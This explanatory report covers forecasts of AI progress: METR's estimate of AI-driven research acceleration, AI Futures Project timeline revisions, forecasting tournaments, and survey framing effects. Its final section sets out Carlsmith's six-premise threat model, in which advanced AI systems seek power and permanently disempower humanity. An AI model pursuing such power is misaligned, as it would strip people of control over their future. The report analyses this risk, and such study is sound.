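When programmers get faster, their company speeds up by less. Someone who does half of a job 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought.

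METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the company's overall pace instead, and found the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR concluded that the pace was around twice the earlier one, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

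METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) summarises the reasons METR gave why the figure could mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

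If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, where the pace is 1.9 times as fast, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. For all developers, whose pace is 1.4 times as fast, the same share gives 1.3. If AI explains only half of Anthropic's acceleration, as it might if Imas and Garicano are right about spending, the result is about 1.45.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics question METR's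 independence because it needs the company's cooperation to get access.

The published benchmark data can also fit more than one trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of models that Anthropic had not released are included.

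These measurements estimate how much AI speeds up research now. They don't give a value for d, which depends on how that speed-up grows and on whether improvements become harder to find. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

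### The successor models

Lifland first revised the model within weeks, in May 2025. He treated both the start date and the strength of superexponential growth as uncertain, and rebuilt the link between AI and research. His medians for the two methods moved to 2029 and 2030. Titotal thought the changes added complexity but no evidence.

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods at the end of 2025. Its simulation starts in 2012, so readers can compare the early years with what happened, and the model allows for diminishing returns to research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

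AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that its authors' median dates for AGI moved later throughout 2025, and it gives the dates and reasons. AGI here means a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The AI 2027 models |
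| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a discussion with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools can slow people down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both changed their forecasts by much more before. Kokotajlo's median went from around 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by that November, and Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024. In January 2026 their medians were December 2030 and January 2035, respectively.

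AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. It estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with the 5.5 to 6 months favoured in December.

#### Coding speed-up as a new input

By August the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because they could not say what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and gave the most weight to the speed-up.

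In its simplest form, the new method assumes that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, the gain's doubling time at 5 months and the Automated Coder's speed-up at 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The first row below uses these values, and each of the others changes one of them.

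| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 times (top of METR's experiment) | 5 months | May 2029 |

These dates span about 20 months, much less than the spread between titotal's curves. The method is less sensitive because it extrapolates over about four doublings instead of ten or more. Its weakness is the data, which consist largely of people's guesses about their own productivity.

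Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates from time horizons, revenue and coding speed-up all gave nearly the same date. This made him slightly more confident, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The update acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, even though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland again set his own forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

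#### The November 2026 forecast

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would rather keep than the world's best human team working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

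The forecasters interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August version of their model had given less than a 4% probability to that much acceleration by November. They then tried several ways of updating the forecast.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
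| Extend the recent rate of progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |

The first method discards more than 96% of the runs and forecasts from the rest. That would be sound if the model had the right form and events had followed one of its unlikely paths. But a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt its form, and the model's developers had looked for what went wrong without reaching a firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May, the forecast date moved later.

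The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's estimate, the ratings and the self-reports all describe Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress is partly a one-off jump, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought the move towards earlier dates was justified but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why the exact position of a few points on one graph had changed so many minds.

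### How the authors graded AI 2027

In August 2026 the authors compared AI 2027's predictions with events and concluded that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60% possible, which would move the arrival to early 2028.

The story's forecast of coding automation in early 2026 was a clear success. The story also put Chinese AI about six months behind the leading American models, and the authors' own comparison of benchmark scores put the gap at about four months. But they had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had. They also doubted that leading American companies had reached the security level in the story, which included protection against criminal hackers and insiders. Their largest error was in predicting how much attention the public would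 pay to AI, as measured by a survey.

The authors were grading their own work, and they chose which measures to include and how to combine them. They left out older predictions, including those on benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which made reality look further behind on that measure.

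By November they estimated that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. This estimate covers one measure, while August's 70% to 90% combined many, so both can be right. Neither is much evidence for or against the simulation, because a story can get the pace of coding automation right for two years even if the curve behind its later chapters is wrong.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

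The 2025 simulation assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, but its authors adjusted their overall forecasts for events outside the model. FutureSearch's forecasters did the same. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that they added about a year, mainly because governments might intervene, or companies might suffer setbacks or not prioritize superhuman coders.

In August 2026 the AI Futures authors admitted that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts assumed no slowdown, and that some of them had been assuming this all along. From then on, every forecast was for progress "as fast as is technically feasible". Part of the difference between their older and newer medians may therefore come from this change in what they were forecasting.

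Companies had already begun to slow down on purpose. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

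A two-week pause delays a forecast by about two weeks if work then resumes at the old speed, which is very little compared with the uncertainty about feedback. An open-ended pause at every leading company would make the forecast's condition false, but that had not happened by November. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, while Donald Trump and the head of Nvidia opposed it. METR was measuring Anthropic's faster pace when Anthropic's chief executive made the call.

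Readers who want a real-world date have to factor in the chance of a slowdown themselves. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If a slowdown is as likely as not, the overall chance is 40%. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause. If that pause happens, nobody will be able to check the no-slowdown forecast for 2027 against events.

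The AI Futures models forecast what a company builds internally, so a system withheld from the public still counts. But the shelved release deprives outsiders of a data point. Since Anthropic's acceleration shows clearly only in its unreleased models, a trend fitted to public models could miss a change of pace for months.

### The case for publishing a flawed model

Titotal objects to presenting rough models as rigorous research and to people making life decisions because of them, but not to making such models as an exercise. He advises plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and he declined to give his own forecast.

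The authors answer that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to start law school either considers that AI might change the profession soon or acts as though it won't, which is also a forecast. They write that the usual alternative to a model is "vibes", and they prefer to use both. They agree that plans should be robust, but a plan that fails if AGI comes early isn't robust.

Titotal could find the faulty multiplier only because the code was published, which also made it possible to measure the error's nine-month effect on the forecast. Nobody can correct an intuition in that way. But publishing the code did not protect most readers, who saw a graph that the model had not produced and had no reason to look at the code.

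Lifland's own record is one test of how much judgement to add to a model's output. In April 2025 his two models gave August 2027 and December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted them and forecast 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 was more accurate than December 2028. Three months later he moved his forecasts earlier again because of METR's report, so it is still unclear whether the model's date or his own was closer.

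The explicit model did record how surprising that report was. The August version had given less than a 4% chance to such a fast acceleration, so its developers had to acknowledge that either the model or their reading of METR's evidence was probably wrong. A forecaster with only an unstated impression could have decided afterwards that the report was about what they had expected.

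## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Lifland used his own judgement to correct his models' output. Surveys and tournaments rely entirely on judgement, usually from many people, and the organisers combine the answers into an average or median. Survey respondents normally answer once and nobody scores them, whereas tournament organisers score each forecast and reward accuracy. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus keep a question open for months or years, and forecasters can revise their answers until it closes.

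Enough of these questions have now resolved, meaning their outcomes are known, to give AI forecasting something like a track record. Most of the resolved questions asked about test scores no more than a few years ahead.

### Steinhardt's contest

In June 2022 the best score on the MATH benchmark was about four times what forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest had expected, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). The contest covered four benchmarks and offered $5,000 in prizes. For each benchmark, forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

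| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Even for 2026, they put the MATH result of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile.

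The MATH error was so large partly by coincidence. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, appeared on the day the question closed. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for June 2025 was wrong either way, because the forecasters expected a score a little over 50% by then and Minerva nearly reached it three years early.

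By June 2023 the best MATH score had risen to 69.6%. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts a year earlier, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned them in advance that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, since he thought combining two existing methods would give 74.2%. He thinks careful forecasters did well in the second year, but he stresses that his own record consists of two questions.

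### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader tournament, usually called the XPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

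In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Four of the results concerned AI performance. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
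| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The difference may only reflect that the experts heard about Minerva sooner. In the tournament's first stage, which ended around the time Minerva appeared, the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stages.

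Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters, however, did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit such algorithms. But a forecast of no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks.

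The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat extrapolating the trend. This supports using trend extrapolation, such as METR's, as a baseline that any panel of experts ought to beat.

### The LEAP panel and recent forecasts

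The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In late 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The best model had scored 0% on these problems when *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test earlier that year. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

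The panel's forecast was clearly too low, because a model reached the score predicted for 2030 about five years early, but it is hard to tell by how much. A reader of the report pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Five successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, which is more likely to reflect luck when many models take a short test.

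In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which METR calculates from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The longest 80% horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

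If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, the panel could have done about as well by extending METR's trend:

| Method | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (METR's rate since 2019) | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (METR's rate since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

The experts' median was slightly below even the slow trend. Their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while the slow trend would reach it in August 2027. Even reaching eight hours at the start of 2030, from 1.5 hours in April 2026, implies a doubling time of about 18 months, so the typical expert seems to have expected a sharp slowdown. The comparison is rough because reasonable changes to METR's curve fitting can raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%, far more than the gap between the first two rows.

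Not every recent forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people to predict benchmark scores for 2025. The median forecasts were about right for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. They were fairly close on tests of computer use and software repair, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

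### Errors in the other direction

The forecasters who underestimated AI in the XPT overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from general pessimism about technology.

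Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved later as well as earlier. Metaculus forecasters once put AGI 50 years away, but by 2025 they expected it in about five years, even under criteria that include robotics, according to Sarma and colleagues. In July 2026, the platform's median for its "first general AI system" was October 2032, roughly two years later than before.

Part of that delay could occur without any bad news about AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it has not already arrived, and an even chance of arriving within five years. This forecaster will give a median of 2030 in 2025 and 2031 in 2026 without having changed their mind. Other shifts do reflect a change of mind, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland's move to later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026.

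Much older predictions of advanced AI were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions looked much like both those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed.

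Any collection of past AGI predictions makes forecasters look too optimistic about AI. A prediction that AGI will arrive by 1985 fails in 1985 if it hasn't arrived, but nobody can show that a prediction of 2090 was too late until AGI exists. Every date that has failed so far was therefore too early. These failures are a good reason to distrust a confident prediction that AGI is 20 years away, but they don't show whether today's forecasters are more likely to be too early or too late.

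### From one-year accuracy to dates decades away

The XPT's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This was a weak test. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. If forecasters are nearly equal in skill, it is hard to tell from their scores whether the more skilled ones tend to hold a particular view of the future. The result gives no reason to prefer the more accurate participants' views on long-term risk, but it doesn't prove that short-term accuracy is irrelevant.

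The experts gave higher probabilities to what happened on the AI questions, but this is weak evidence that they are more trustworthy about AI in the long run. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depended on improvements in language models, so one surprise about those models could produce all four results. Forecasting how fast AI's test scores will rise is also different from forecasting how dangerous AI will be. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the tournament were more worried about long-term risks, especially from AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

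Even perfect accuracy over a few years would not show that a forecaster is right about dates decades away. A forecaster who expects steady doubling and one who expects an S-curve can make almost identical predictions for the first three years, so a tournament that covers only those years would give them nearly equal scores.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which two of the XPT's organisers co-wrote, anticipated this problem. It argued that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will count heavily against the superforecasters, but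 if he doesn't, it will provide little evidence about which group forecasts better, because both thought that outcome much more likely.

Even the short-term record covers only some of the questions asked. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Short-term and clearly worded questions resolve first, so they make up most of any early score.

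### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which is defined the same way but for occupations instead of tasks.

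| Median year | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 |

In the newer survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years after the date for every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time economic deployment takes. But respondents were told in both questions to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap therefore looks more like an effect of wording than a considered forecast. Thinking about whole occupations may bring to mind difficulties that people overlook when they think about tasks.

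Forecasts also depend on whether a question gives a year and asks for a probability (fixed-date) or gives a probability and asks for a year (fixed-probability). *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, used both forms, one per respondent. According to Sarma and colleagues, this kind of framing can move the AI Impacts dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is as large as the 13-year change between the two AI Impacts surveys. Wording probably didn't cause that change, because AI Impacts repeated its questions, but anyone comparing surveys with different wording could easily mistake a framing effect for new information about AI.

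LEAP's median AGI date is easy to misread. The experts' median year of 2050 is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Multiplying 80% by one half gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057. Both figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. The panel's definition is also demanding, since AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

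The institute itself misread an earlier LEAP question, which asked what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The first version of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios. But a panelist who is sure a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" will answer 25%, even if they see almost no chance that a majority will choose it. After readers objected, the institute corrected the post and its report.

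The rules for resolving a question can matter as much as the question. In 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH, well above the official best of 69.6%. Steinhardt's rules excluded it because contestants in the original maths competitions could not use calculators. Looser questions are even harder to score. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra revisits her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top maths journal that year. She had thought that recent AI proofs clearly refuted it, but found the answer more ambiguous when she scored it.

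#### Very small probabilities

Wording affects estimates of small probabilities far more than other estimates. In an experiment connected with the XPT, members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among those who saw odds for various unlikely events and then answered in odds such as "1 in 1,000".

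Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may choose 1% or 5% because these look like small percentages. But 5% is 1 in 20, which looks very high next to the odds of an asteroid strike. The experiment does not separate the effect of the odds format from the effect of the examples.

The effect of question format on experts is unknown. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A reader agreed but said that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of nearly a million, an estimate of 1% would become 1 in 100,000. Anyone who uses such estimates in a risk model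 needs to know which format produced them.

### Why a hundred forecasters may count as three

Averaging helps because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Suppose that each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error, if errors average zero), and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of the sum has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of different forecasters. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

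Variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
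| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many people take part, the effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, adding 900 people to a panel of 100 barely raises the effective number, while lowering the correlation to 0.1 nearly triples it.

Shared errors also make a panel look more certain than it should. An analyst who treats 100 forecasters as independent will estimate the error of their average from how much they disagree, but disagreement reflects only the part of the error that they don't share. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the typical error of the average is 6.6 times as large as the analyst's estimate.

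The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. In the XPT, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so their errors were not all shared. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no correlation between individual forecasters' errors, and for AI questions it would be very hard to estimate. The estimate would require each person's errors on many resolved questions, and the XPT has four benchmark results. These results are also not independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four would count as 1.6 independent results by the same formula.

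Some XPT participants cited Steinhardt's contest, which is direct evidence of at least one shared influence. One took its MATH result as a warning not to underestimate future progress. Reading about the same result probably made participants' errors more alike, but it may also have made them smaller. The formula holds σ² constant, so it leaves out this possible benefit.

The same difficulty arises when groups come to agree. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. The averages can't show whether the two groups reasoned separately or reacted to the same few announcements.

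## Models that multiply the steps to a catastrophe

Someone who answers a survey question about AI catastrophe has to judge everything at once, from the pace of research to the response of governments. A step-by-step risk model splits the question into a chain of conditions and multiplies their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. For three conditions:

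P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The upright bar means "given". The formula is correct however strongly the conditions depend on each other, as long as each probability takes all the earlier conditions into account. If the modeller instead uses P(B) and P(C), the chances of B and C on their own, the answer is generally right only when the conditions are independent.

Nuclear engineers used this approach on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke reactor accidents into smaller failures, estimated how likely each one was and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the engineers' methods work well when analysts can list in advance how a machine may fail. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose AI system because it works in open-ended settings and its errors may be hard to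 notice. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two recent adaptations of the approach, both of which came after a much simpler model.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. His argument is about systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with a faulty goal may have a reason to seek it.

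| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
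| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

All six numbers are personal judgements. For the first, 65%, Carlsmith relied on expert opinion and on research at Open Philanthropy, where he worked. His report cites Biological Anchors, and if that model put advanced AI too late, the 65% was probably too low. His 80% allows for a world in which collections of specialised tools do most of the work and no system plans for itself.

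He was least sure how to think about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but perhaps much easier to build one that behaves well in the situations that actually arise. Testing might also expose many of the systems that would behave badly. For the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, but he was pessimistic about international coordination. The fifth premise is far from certain even if the fourth holds, because the fourth requires only $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

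In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but earlier arrival of advanced AI cannot explain the whole increase, because setting the first premise to 100% raises the product to only 7.9%. He must also have raised some of the later probabilities or given more weight to catastrophes that his premises don't cover.

Modest changes to several probabilities can double the result. Raising the first five by 6 to 11 points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, gives a product of 10%. Lowering them by similar amounts gives 2.6%. With Carlsmith's low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

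### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is hard to control and institutions are careless, so each step has a probability of 0.9. In the other, each step has a probability of 0.1. The steps are independent within each world.

A modeller who doesn't know which world is real will give each step the average probability, 0.5, and multiply the six together to get 1.6%. But all six steps happen 53.1% of the time in the first world (0.9⁶) and one time in a million in the second (0.1⁶). The correct answer is the average of those two figures, 26.6%, which is 17 times the modeller's estimate.

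The error grows with the length of the chain.

| Steps | Multiplying the averages | Correct probability | Correct ÷ multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 32.8% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.6% | 17 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | 179 |

Each average of 0.5 is a good estimate for a single step considered alone. It is too low once the earlier steps have happened, because every success is evidence that the first world is the real one. The correct conditional probabilities are 50% for the first step, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest. Their product is 26.6%.

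A shared cause can also make the multiplied figure too high. If three of the six steps have a probability of 0.9 and the other three 0.1 in one world, and the values are reversed in a second, equally likely world, each step still averages 0.5. But the true probability of all six steps happening is 0.07% in both worlds, less than a twentieth of the 1.6% found by multiplying the averages. Something like this could happen if the conditions that make early accidents likely also lead governments to regulate AI strictly, making later steps less likely.

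Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities. He wrote, for example, that very damaging power-seeking becomes much more likely once the second and third premises hold. But he worried that people struggle to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. In the six-step example, that would mean giving a late step 60% when it should get 90%. Nobody can check whether his 65% and 40% account for enough of this connection.

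### Too many steps and too few routes

Some critics think long chains of premises make almost anything look unlikely. People are reluctant to call a premise nearly certain, so each added premise tends to lower the final probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get a final probability above about 53% with six premises, or above about 12% with twenty. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky, who calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

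To test for the effect, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original result. He also reversed the premises to describe how humanity avoids catastrophe, and again got about 95% for a good outcome. However, he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, and he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Giving each version to different people would be a better test.

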